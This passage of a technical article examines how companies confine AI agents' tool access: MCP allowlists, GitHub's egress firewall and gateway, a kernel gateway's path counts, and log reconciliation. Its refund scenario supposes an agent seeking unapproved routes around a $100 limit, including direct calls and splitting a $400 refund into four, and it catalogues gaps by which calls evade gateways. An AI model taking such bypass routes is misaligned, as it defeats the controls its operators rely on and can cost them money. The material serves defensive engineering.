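In Cursor, administrators can also choose which of a server's tools may run. The shop could allow a server's order lookups but not its refund tool. For local servers, administrators can limit network access to a list of destinations or turn it off.

| | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot | OpenAI Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it matches a local server | Exact command and arguments | Exact command and arguments | Name and command | Command string, with wildcards |
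| How it matches a remote server | URL, with wildcards | URL, with wildcards | Name and URL | URL, with wildcards |
| Can a name alone be enough? | Yes, if the list has no stricter entries for that type of server | Yes, under the same condition in Visual Studio Code | No | No |
| Where administrators set the policy | Console, device management or file | Repository, device management or file | Cloud service, macOS device management or file | Web dashboard |

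None of the four allowlists contains a rule about a tool's arguments, so the $100 threshold still has to be in the gateway. The allowlists are meant to ensure that the agent application uses the gateway. If the shop lists the refund server's own address, the list will allow the application to connect to that server directly.

### Usage records from the client

Before writing an allowlist, a company needs to know which servers its employees already use. The agent applications can report this through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs and measurements to a central collector.

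Claude Code includes the names of MCP servers and tools in its events if the administrator sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. Codex can export tool results, approval decisions and MCP server usage. OpenAI uses these logs to learn which tools and servers its own staff's agents use (OpenAI, 2026).

Separate settings control what Copilot records, and all are off by default. One adds the employee's account and machine name. Another, `toolArguments`, records the names of MCP servers and tools, but also the arguments and the commands that the agent runs. A company that wants to know which servers its developers use therefore also has to collect much more sensitive data, possibly including customers' details and passwords.

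These records can reveal calls that bypass the gateway. If Claude Code logs a call to `issue_refund` and the gateway has no matching entry, the call probably went to another server. The tool's name is more useful than the server's, because an employee could name the refund server `test-runner` and the records would presumably show that name. The client's records also cover tools that change only files on the laptop, which the payment processor's records do not.

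### One application at a time

A managed policy restricts only the application that reads it. If the shop's policy stops Claude Code from loading the local refund server, the same configuration entry may still work in Cursor or any other MCP client on the laptop, so the shop has to write and deploy a policy for each client. *Enforce Organization-Wide MCP Policies*, from JFrog, which sells software for managing packages and tools, describes separate deployments for Claude Code, Cursor and Visual Studio Code. An employee can also install a client that has no policy, unless the shop controls which applications people may run.

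This can happen within a single Visual Studio Code window. The editor can run Claude and Codex agents as well as Copilot, but those agents can't enforce Copilot's managed settings, so Microsoft disables the agents by default wherever such settings apply. Since version 1.147, an administrator can allow them again, but Microsoft warns that their sessions then run without Copilot's MCP, permission and sandbox controls. A company that allows them would need to check that Claude's or OpenAI's own policy covers them.

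The allowlist also doesn't apply to shell commands, because running one doesn't load an MCP server. Administrators can forbid particular commands, but these rules only match a command's text. Anthropic notes that a rule against `curl`, a program for making web requests, doesn't match when the agent calls the program by its full path. To restrict network access however a command is written, Anthropic recommends a sandbox with a managed list of domains.

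Finally, the policy is only as secure as the laptop it is stored on. The operating system can stop an ordinary user from editing a file in a system directory, which is why Anthropic considers policies on the device stronger than those from its console. But an employee with administrator rights, or an agent running with those rights, may be able to delete the file. Device management software can restore the file and report that it was missing.

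A personal laptop usually has no such file. The console's policy for Claude Code and the repository's policy for Copilot can still apply, because the applications fetch them when the employee signs in with her work account. If she signs in with a private account, neither policy applies.

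## GitHub Agentic Workflows and locking down outgoing connections

An egress lockdown applies to every program in the agent's environment, whereas a managed client policy restricts one application, and its list of servers doesn't cover the agent's shell commands. The lockdown blocks all outgoing connections except a few approved ones, so if the gateway is the only approved route to the tools, a call that doesn't go through it fails.

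GitHub built Agentic Workflows on this principle. The product runs coding agents in GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs on a code repository. The agents can, for instance, sort bug reports or investigate a failed build. Developers describe the job in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns it into an ordinary Actions workflow. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), GitHub made the product generally available on October 28, 2026.

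By default, everything in a GitHub Actions job shares one trust domain, so an agent there could read other programs' secrets and contact any host. The design in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

### The layout and the credentials

The agent runs in a container on the job's virtual machine. GitHub's *Security Architecture* page for Agentic Workflows describes these routes out of it:

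```
agent container
├── Squid proxy (the firewall)
│   ├── approved web domains
│   └── MCP gateway
│       ├── GitHub MCP server (own container) ──> GitHub
│       └── other tool servers (own containers)
└── API proxy ──> model provider
```

The agent reaches even the gateway through Squid, a widely used web proxy, so the gateway's address has to be on the firewall's list of allowed domains. The API proxy is a model proxy.

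GitHub wanted the agent to have no access to secrets, and it placed the credentials accordingly:

| Credential | Location |
|---|---|
| Key for the model | API proxy |
| Keys for the tool servers, including a GitHub token | MCP gateway, which passes each key to its own server |
| Permission to write to the repository | Separate jobs that run after the agent has finished |
| Key for the gateway itself | The agent's MCP client |

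The last key is an exception to the rule, but it only lets its holder make calls that the gateway checks anyway.

The agent can't change the repository directly. It submits each change, such as a new pull request, to a server that stores the request. After the agent exits, fixed filters check the number of changes and remove unwanted content, such as secrets. A workflow might allow at most three pull requests per run. The workflow's AI engine then runs again in a separate job, with a security-focused prompt, to look for malicious code and leaked credentials. If it finds none, another job with write permission applies the remaining changes. The shop could treat refunds the same way, with the agent filing requests and a later job paying them.

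A workflow's configuration determines how much of this protection it gets. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. In strict mode, the compiler rejects workflows that give the agent write permissions.

An agent can read issues through either the GitHub MCP server or the GitHub command-line program. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, an integrity filter on both routes hides content from authors the workflow doesn't trust. If the filter covered only the MCP server, an agent could still read the hidden issues through the command-line program.

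### What the gateway specification requires

In version 1.14.0 of GitHub's draft gateway specification, four groups of requirements affect which calls the gateway covers.

Clients can reach the gateway only over HTTP. The gateway then passes their calls to stdio servers in containers or to HTTP servers. A server that the agent starts from its own shell bypasses the gateway, so the firewall and the lack of keys have to make such a server useless.

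**Authentication.** Every request except the health check needs the gateway's API key. A single key is enough for a workflow that runs one agent, but the shop can't use it to identify which employee asked for a refund. For an HTTP server, the gateway can also obtain a short-lived identity token from GitHub Actions and attach it to each request. The server must verify the token because the gateway doesn't.

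Each stdio server runs in its own container with its own environment variables, and the gateway must not share credentials between servers. If an attacker took over the shop's ticketing server, the payment key would still be in another container.

If the configuration is invalid or any server fails to start, the gateway exits without opening its port, and the agent has no MCP tools. Once the gateway is running, it returns errors for a broken server and keeps serving the others. When it can't connect to an HTTP server, it must either report the error or use a fallback, such as a retry or a cached response. For refunds, the shop should choose to report the error.

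The specification is weaker on tool filters. A workflow can list the tools that a server may offer, but the gateway passes this list to the agent's configuration. None of the compliance tests checks that the gateway refuses a call to an unlisted tool. According to GitHub's architecture page, unlisted tools are blocked, so GitHub's own gateway may well refuse such calls. A company using another implementation would have to test whether its gateway does too.

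### How a direct connection fails

The firewall has its own documentation, also titled GitHub's *Security Architecture*. Suppose a program in the agent's container tries to contact a service directly. Several controls stand in the way:

1. **A default-deny network policy.** Rules on the host machine drop every packet from the agent's network unless it goes to Squid or to an approved name server. They also cover containers that the agent starts itself. Protocols other than web traffic, such as SSH, fail here.
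2. **A forward proxy.** Rules inside the container redirect web connections to Squid, even if a program ignores its proxy settings. Squid reads the hostname, which an encrypted connection reveals as it opens. It checks a blocklist and then an allowlist, and refuses any host that neither list mentions.
3. **Controlled name resolution.** The agent can send lookups only to approved name servers, by default Google's. This isn't complete protection, because an approved server still passes lookups on to the domain's owner. In a stricter design, the proxy looks up all outside names, and the agent can resolve only the few internal names it needs.
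4. **Credentials outside the environment.** If a connection gets through anyway, the service receives a request without a valid key.

The network controls back each other up. If Squid crashes, connections time out. If the redirection rules are missing, the host's rules still drop the traffic. The only failure GitHub identifies that would open the network is someone with administrator rights on the host removing its rules. GitHub accepts that risk because such a person could already read the job's secrets.

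The lockdown is closer to Anderson's reference monitor than a client setting is, because the agent's own software can't switch it off. But it is far from the small, verifiable mechanism he required, because GitHub has to trust the firewall, the API proxy, the gateway, the container software and the operating system kernel. Rojas reports that workflows can now also run agents in very small virtual machines, which should reduce reliance on a shared kernel.

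Companies can also use the firewall without the rest of Agentic Workflows, but then they have to protect credentials themselves. The firewall doesn't stop an agent from reading files, so the agent could find an SSH key on disk. GitHub's stand-alone example passes a GitHub token into the agent's environment and allows connections to GitHub's API, so that agent could call GitHub without going through a gateway.

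### The $400 refund without a route or a key

Suppose the shop moves its support agent into a locked-down container. The agent can connect only to the tool gateway and a model proxy, and the payment key is on the refund server behind the gateway. A customer asks for a $400 refund, the gateway holds the call for a supervisor to review, and the model tries to find a quicker way to issue the refund.

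| What the agent tries | Effect of having no route | Effect of having no key |
|---|---|---|
| A shell command that contacts the payment processor | The connection fails. | The processor would reject the request. |
| A call to the refund server's own address | The connection fails. | The server would reject a caller without the gateway's certificate. |
| Starting an old copy of `refund-server.js` | The program runs but can't reach the processor. | The program has no payment key to send. |
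| Four $100 refunds through the gateway | None | None |

The first three attempts fail for two independent reasons: the agent has no route to the processor, and it has no key. If somebody later added the processor's domain to the allowlist so that the agent could check exchange rates, the refund would still fail without a key. The missing route would also stop the refund if an employee pasted a key into the conversation.

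The fourth attempt uses the approved route, so only the gateway's rules can stop it. Those rules matter more after a lockdown because every refund the agent makes then depends on them.

### The same controls on servers and laptops

On a server, Kubernetes can enforce the default-deny rule with a network policy. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, a 2026 article by an engineer who built an MCP platform, gives an example for tool servers. It allows encrypted web traffic to every address that starts with 10, a range that companies use for internal networks. A policy that broad would be a poor choice for the shop's agent, because it would probably include the refund server. If the agent, the gateway and the model proxy share a Kubernetes namespace, a narrower version could look like this:

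```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: support-agent-egress
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: { app: support-agent }
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: { app: tool-gateway }
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: { app: model-proxy }
    ports:
    - port: 443
```

The policy allows no name lookups, so the shop would write the two addresses into the container's hosts file. InfoQ warns that the cluster's network software has to enforce such policies and that some default installations don't, so the shop's policy could be correct and still block nothing.

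A company can't apply the same rule to a whole laptop, because the employee needs her browser and email. Instead, it has to confine the agent and the programs the agent starts. GitHub made local sandboxing for Copilot generally available on October 7 (GitHub, 2026). The sandbox uses the operating system's controls to limit files, network access and Git credentials. It is off by default in the Copilot app (GitHub, 2026). If a user turns it on and the operating system can't enforce the policy, the agent's shell stops with an error.

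Keys on a laptop need separate attention because the agent inherits environment variables, including any keys in them, from the program that starts it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists two failures it guards against: an agent inheriting keys and an agent reading a password file "to save you a step". The employee should remove keys from the environment before starting the agent and keep her credential files outside the folders it can read.

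Buyers also have to ask which processes a firewall covers. GitHub's Copilot coding agent uses a different firewall from Agentic Workflows. GitHub says this firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, not MCP servers or setup steps. If the refund server ran as an MCP server for the coding agent, the firewall would not stop it from contacting the payment processor.

In several incidents in 2026, agents escaped test environments that their operators believed were isolated, so a company should test its lockdown. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* includes a test that checks that a request to an allowed domain succeeds and one to `example.com` fails. The shop should run similar requests from inside the agent's container to the payment processor, the refund server and an unapproved name server. It should also search the container for keys, and repeat the tests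 whenever somebody changes the network or the agent's image.

### What a lockdown can't settle

A rule that allows `github.com` lets the agent reach every repository there, not only the shop's. Tunnel traffic raises the same problem, since it can share a hostname with ordinary model requests. GitHub's firewall can optionally decrypt traffic and filter it by path, to limit an agent to addresses under `/myorg/`, for example. It creates a new certificate authority for each session, valid for at most a day. With decryption on, programs that accept only a particular certificate stop working, and the proxy can read everything the agent sends. Path rules wouldn't enforce the $100 limit if the amount is in the request body.

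**Tools that the provider runs.** Even when outgoing connections are locked down, the agent must still reach its model, and a model request can start tool calls in the provider's network. GitHub warns that its API proxy doesn't authenticate programs inside the agent's container, so any code there can presumably send model requests with the proxy's key. The proxy therefore has to remove or restrict provider-run tools in each request.

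**Local effects.** An agent can delete a folder or change a script without using the network. In GitHub Actions this does limited harm, because each job starts on a clean machine and the staged checks examine the changes before they reach the repository. On a laptop the changes remain, so a script the agent altered in its sandbox might run the next day under the employee's account, with her keys and full network access.

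### Four layers beyond the gateway

Keeping keys away from the agent moves them to the gateway and the servers behind it, so those servers need protection too. InfoQ's article proposes four layers, each with controls at the earliest point where a company can trust them:

| Layer | Typical failure | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | A tool runs its arguments as a command | Code that treats arguments only as data, with an automatic check before release |
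| Management infrastructure | A test console accepts anyone on the network | Authentication on every management address |
| Outbound trust | A server sends its credentials to an outside address | An egress allowlist and narrow tokens |
| Semantic integrity | A tool's definition changes after approval | A stored hash of the definition, with review of changes |

According to the article, a gateway plays a partial role in only two of the four layers. The evidence for the first two layers comes from about thirty flaws in MCP software published in the first sixty days of 2026. Thirteen involved tool input that reached a command interpreter, and six affected development or management tools. The engineer's team found a test console open to its internal network without a login and took twenty minutes to shut it down.

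A flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server shows why the third layer is separate. An attacker could supply a web address where the server expected the name of a cloud resource, and the server would call that address and send its own identity token with the request. Checking the caller's identity wouldn't have stopped an attacker with a valid login. An egress allowlist could have blocked the connection, and a narrower token would have given the attacker less access. Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind its API gateway, and uses network policies to restrict outbound calls.

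For the shop, the third layer means the refund server should connect only to the payment processor. The fourth layer would catch a refund tool that gained a new "recipient account" parameter after approval. It wouldn't catch new code behind an unchanged definition, so the article adds monitoring of which addresses each server contacts and how much data it moves.

### Broken builds, slow approvals and growing lists

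The main objection to a lockdown is that it slows developers down. When a build downloads a package from a new address, it fails, and somebody has to find out why, request an exception and wait for another team to approve it. Under pressure, the approvers accept broad entries and rarely remove old ones, until the allowlist permits most of what the company meant to block. Isolating tools in short-lived containers also added 50 to 200 milliseconds to each call in InfoQ's tests, a delay users may notice in an interactive assistant.

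GitHub's design partly supports this objection. Installing all the usual developer tools inside the agent's container would have required allowing more network destinations. GitHub instead lets the agent use programs already on the host machine, mostly through read-only access, and hides selected folders. This keeps the allowlist shorter but exposes more of the host's files.

Better tooling partly addresses the objection. Agentic Workflows has ready-made groups of domains for common needs, such as Python or Node packages, so developers don't have to discover each address through a failed build. When the Copilot coding agent's firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it, so the developer knows what access to ask for.

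These groups broaden the allowlist, and almost anyone can upload to public package registries. In October, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a package firewall that inspects downloads for signs of malware and can hold back new releases for a set period. It protects only machines configured to use it. If the lockdown also blocks the public registries, packages can be installed only through the firewall, and the allowlist needs just one destination for packages instead of many.

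Slow approvals and old exceptions are mostly process problems. In Agentic Workflows, each workflow's file contains its allowlist, so a developer can propose a new domain together with the code that needs it, and a reviewer can approve both at once. Strict mode rejects wildcard domains. An exception for one workflow doesn't affect the others, and a team can find unused entries by checking the firewall's logs. But the firewall has no organization-wide policy, so a company with a hundred workflows has a hundred lists to review.

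The effort also varies a good deal between agents. InfoQ's engineer found that most tool servers needed three to five internal services and one or two external ones, which is a manageable list. The shop's support agent needs only the gateway and the model proxy, so its list should rarely change. It makes sense to lock that agent down first, since a mistake there could cost the shop money. A coding agent that installs new packages every day will need more exceptions, and the shop can reduce the risk by keeping payment keys out of its environment from the start.

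## A research operating system that counted its unchecked paths

A company tests an egress lockdown by trying a few connections that should fail, which covers only the routes somebody thought of. *Governed MCP* (2026) tried to list every path from an agent to the system it runs on. The first version reported 123 paths and claimed that all of them passed through the gateway's check. The revised version withdraws that claim and counts 59 paths, of which 43 pass through the check.

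### A gateway inside the kernel

Governed MCP is part of Anima OS, an experimental operating system with about 286,000 lines of Rust code. Its tool gateway runs in the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory, files and devices for all other programs. Unlike a framework hook, the gateway is protected from other code in the agent's process, unless that code exploits a flaw in the kernel.

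Agents run as WebAssembly modules, which are compiled programs that can use only their own memory and the functions their host provides. In the first version of the paper, Anima OS provided 15 functions. Twelve covered files, the network, memory and operations on agents, and three let an agent list, examine and call MCP tools. The revised version has 18 functions and 20 tools. The system refuses to load a module that asks for any other function.

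The gateway puts each tool call through six steps:

1. It checks that the call has the right format.
2. It checks how far the system trusts this agent.
3. It checks how many calls the agent has made recently.
4. It searches the arguments for known attack patterns.
5. It asks a language model whether the action is dangerous, and reads the probability of the answer directly instead of letting the model write a reply.
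6. It compares the call with a set of fixed rules.

If the model is unavailable, the gateway denies the call. The model step takes about a third to half a second, and the rest adds 11 microseconds.

The path counts measure only whether a call reaches the gateway's check, and the check can still make the wrong decision. On the author's own test set, the gateway blocked 30 of 37 dangerous calls but also 9 of 64 harmless ones. It also can't yet connect to outside servers over Streamable HTTP, although the first version listed that transport as supported, so it has not had hundreds of services behind it as Uber's and Snap's gateways have.

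Moving the gateway into the kernel makes it hard to tamper with but doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small enough to verify. Most of the kernel has nothing to do with tool calls, but a flaw in any of it might let an attacker alter the gateway.

### From 123 paths to 59

The first count used a list of paths generated from the WebAssembly interface definition. Each function contributed about eight paths, one for each combination of argument types or error branch that led to a side effect. A counter recorded every path that reached the gateway's check, and the test passed when all 123 had been recorded exactly once.

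This is good evidence that those 15 functions call the check. But the list came from the interface the gateway was built to cover, so the test couldn't have found a path outside that interface. The first version treated the interface as the agent's only legitimate way to reach the system.

The revised count includes system calls, the requests that ordinary programs make to the kernel from "ring 3", the processor's least privileged mode. Of the 16 paths that skip the check, the author highlights six system calls that reach resources: `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`. Judging by their names, they store and retrieve data and exchange messages. The other ten presumably don't reach anything that the gateway protects, though an auditor would want to know why each one skips the check.

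The six calls matter if an agent runs as a ring 3 program or can get one to act for it. For the shop, `send_msg` might be the most worrying, because an agent that can't issue a refund could use it to ask another agent to issue one. The plan is to route all six calls through the gateway at a later milestone. Until then, the paper claims complete mediation only for the WebAssembly functions and the MCP tools.

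### The isolation condition

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the system from the first case, has an agent prove that each payment keeps within a budget. A component called the Airlock checks the proofs and runs the calls. A count of unchecked paths is meant to show whether an agent can get around such a component. Ciliberto and colleagues state formally that the Airlock covers everything an agent does only when every other route to an effect is closed. They count every process that runs for the agent as part of it, including any program the model starts.

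Their isolation condition has three parts:

- Nothing the agent does outside its approved calls, through any channel, changes the world, the system's records or a tool that is running.
- A tool receives only the call's input from the agent, and that input is fixed when the call starts.
- What happens during the call doesn't depend on anything the agent is computing at the time.

Suppose the condition holds. Let $E_T^{\alpha}(i,s,s')$ mean that tool *T*, called with input *i* in state *s*, can lead to state *s′* while agent *α* is present. Let $E_T^{\bullet}$ mean the same with none of the agent's processes running. Then for every agent, including a hostile one,

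$$E_T^{\alpha}(i,s,s') \implies E_T^{\bullet}(i,s,s').$$

The agent adds no new outcomes, so the shop can study the refund tool's behavior once, without the agent. The result still applies after the shop switches to another model.

Suppose the condition fails at a shop that limits refunds to $1,000 a day. The Airlock's ledger shows $700 in refunds for the day, but the agent finds a copy of the payment key and refunds another $400 directly, so the real total is $1,100.

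If the ledger doesn't record direct refunds, it still shows $700, and the Airlock would accept a proof for another $300. The proof would be valid, but it would rely on an outdated ledger. If the ledger does record direct refunds, the Airlock's model of each tool is wrong unless it allows for one arriving during a call. But a direct refund could break the budget at any moment, so with that allowance no call can be proved safe, and the Airlock has to reject them all. The only other possibility is that the ledger is accurate and within the agreed limits while the shop still loses money it meant to protect, which would mean the limits were wrong.

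Ciliberto and colleagues note that isolation is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep some direct access if the models cover everything it could do with that access. For example, if the payment processor capped the agent's own key at $100 a day, the shop could reserve $100 of the budget for that key and let the Airlock manage the other $900.

### Listing the paths in an ordinary deployment

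Most companies won't prove isolation for their systems, but they can make a list like the one in Governed MCP. The first count suggests starting from an effect, such as a refund, and looking for everything that can cause it, because an auditor who starts from the gateway's configuration will find only the calls that the gateway handles. Yu (2026) similarly notes in *Metis* that an agent's tools can produce the same effect while passing different permission checks.

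For refunds, the auditor could ask the payment processor for every active key and login, find out where each one is stored, and list the programs that can use it. The five questions from the first case then describe each path:

| Who sends the call? | Over what channel? | Where does it run? | Whose credential? | What could refuse $400? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | MCP, through the gateway | Refund server | The server's key | Host, gateway, refund server, processor |
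| Support agent | MCP, straight to the refund server | Refund server | The server's key | Host, network rule, refund server, processor |
| Support application, through `resolve_complaint` | Function call, then HTTPS | The application | An old payment key | Framework hook, the function, network rule, processor |
| Agent on a developer's laptop | Standard input | The laptop | A copied payment key | Agent application, local server, processor |

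A component in the last column could refuse the refund, but it may have no rule requiring it to. In this shop only the gateway has the $100 rule, so a $400 refund can go through on the other three paths.

The auditor should also write down what each control leaves out. *Stop Means Stop* does this for controls on agent frameworks. A wrapper misses any tool that developers forget to wrap. A program that scans source code for unwrapped calls can miss those in third-party libraries. Operating-system confinement covers everything a process sends over the network, but files and shared memory need separate rules.

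Some entries can be checked automatically. Kodathala wrote a command-line program that reads the configuration files of common agent runtimes and reports an error if the gateway is installed next to built-in shell, file or web tools that do the same job. *ZeroGate*, a 2026 paper on agent runtimes, proposes two live tests. The operator attempts a direct call with the agent's actual credentials, then stops the gateway and checks that nothing else can carry out the protected operation. The shop could do this with a one-cent refund on a test order. If the refund succeeds while the gateway is off, the auditor knows there is another path, even without knowing beforehand where it is.

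### Comparing the gateway's log with the tool's own

An inventory lists paths that a call could take, while logs can reveal the paths that calls took, including some that nobody listed. The gateway's own log isn't enough for this, however well the company protects it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log and concedes that the log never captures an action that bypasses its gateway. Signatures and hash chains can show that nobody has altered the entries, but not that every action has an entry.

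*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore requires a second record that the agent doesn't write and in which every relevant action must appear. The auditor checks each record for entries missing from the other. For refunds, the payment service's record is the obvious choice, since no money moves without the service.

Here is an invented example. In one month, the payment service records 1,000 refunds and the gateway records 940. The shop matches them by refund number and finds all 940 in the payment service's record, so the other 60 took another route. The payment service also records which key or login made each refund:

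| Credential | Refunds missing from the gateway's log | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Refund server's key | 25 | Direct calls to the refund server |
| Old payment key | 30 | `resolve_complaint` |
| Employee's login to the payment service's website | 5 | People issuing refunds by hand |

The last five probably weren't tool calls. The shop could tell only because each route had its own credential. Similarly, for an agent that sends email, Zhao recommends that the mail gateway record which client sent each message.

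Subtracting the totals isn't enough to count the refunds that bypassed the gateway. Suppose the payment service paid only 930 of the 940 refunds the gateway approved. The totals would still differ by 60, but 70 refunds would have bypassed the gateway.

Matching the entries requires an identifier that both logs contain. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution whose tool logs were good enough for debugging but couldn't be connected to customers' cases. The institution made a case number mandatory on every MCP tool call, which meant developers had to update every tool that didn't accept one. Its auditors could then reconstruct all the calls behind a decision.

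The log also needs enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes the share of actions that appear in a log from how much of each action an auditor can reconstruct. A gateway that logged "refund issued" 940 times without amounts or order numbers would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The auditor could count the missing refunds but couldn't identify them.

If the gateway logs a refund only after the refund server replies, a refund that goes through despite a timeout can be mistaken for a bypass. The payment routine in Ciliberto and colleagues' design avoids this by recording each payment under a new identifier before sending it, and reusing that identifier for any retry.

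The second record may be incomplete too. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a call sign a receipt for it. But if a log holds 20 receipts and its operator returns only ten, those ten will still pass verification. The shop should therefore get the refund list directly from the payment service and check it against the money that left its account.

Zhao's rules for a verdict are stricter than a simple match rate. If the shop claims that every agent refund goes through the gateway, one confirmed exception contradicts the claim. To support it, the shop needs evidence that the records cover every refund in the period. If part of a necessary log is missing and there is no confirmed exception, the claim is undecidable. Claims about actions that leave no outside record, such as deleting a file on a laptop, are often undecidable because the only evidence may be telemetry from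 the agent application itself.

If all 1,000 refunds in a month match, that shows only that no refund bypassed the gateway that month. An unused open path leaves no record in either log, so the shop still needs the inventory and the live tests.

### Why a percentage of paths is a weak measure

The percentage of paths a gateway covers doesn't show how much harm an agent can do through the rest. A shop with 50 paths and one gap has 98% coverage, but if the gap is a shell with access to the payment key, an agent can use it to issue any refund that the other 49 paths would have blocked. Agents also don't spread their calls evenly over the available paths, because after the gateway refuses a call, the open path still works.

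The number also depends on how the auditor counts. Governed MCP's revised list gives 43 out of 59, or 73%. The first method counted each function about eight times. Keeping that method and adding only the six open system calls would have given 123 out of 129, or 95%, even though the same six calls would be open in both cases.

Unlisted paths make the percentage most misleading because it doesn't count them. The first version of Governed MCP scored 100%, and the score fell when the search for paths covered more places. A company that rewards its teams for a high percentage gives them a reason to stop looking for more paths.

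A short list of open paths for each important effect is more useful than a percentage. A reader learns more about the system from the six system calls that *Governed MCP* names than from either of its percentages. For refunds, the shop's list would have three entries, each with the credential the path uses and the person responsible for closing it. *ZeroGate*'s reporting rule also applies here. It requires a control that only observes calls to be labelled as such, and it doesn't count a route without enforcement towards coverage.
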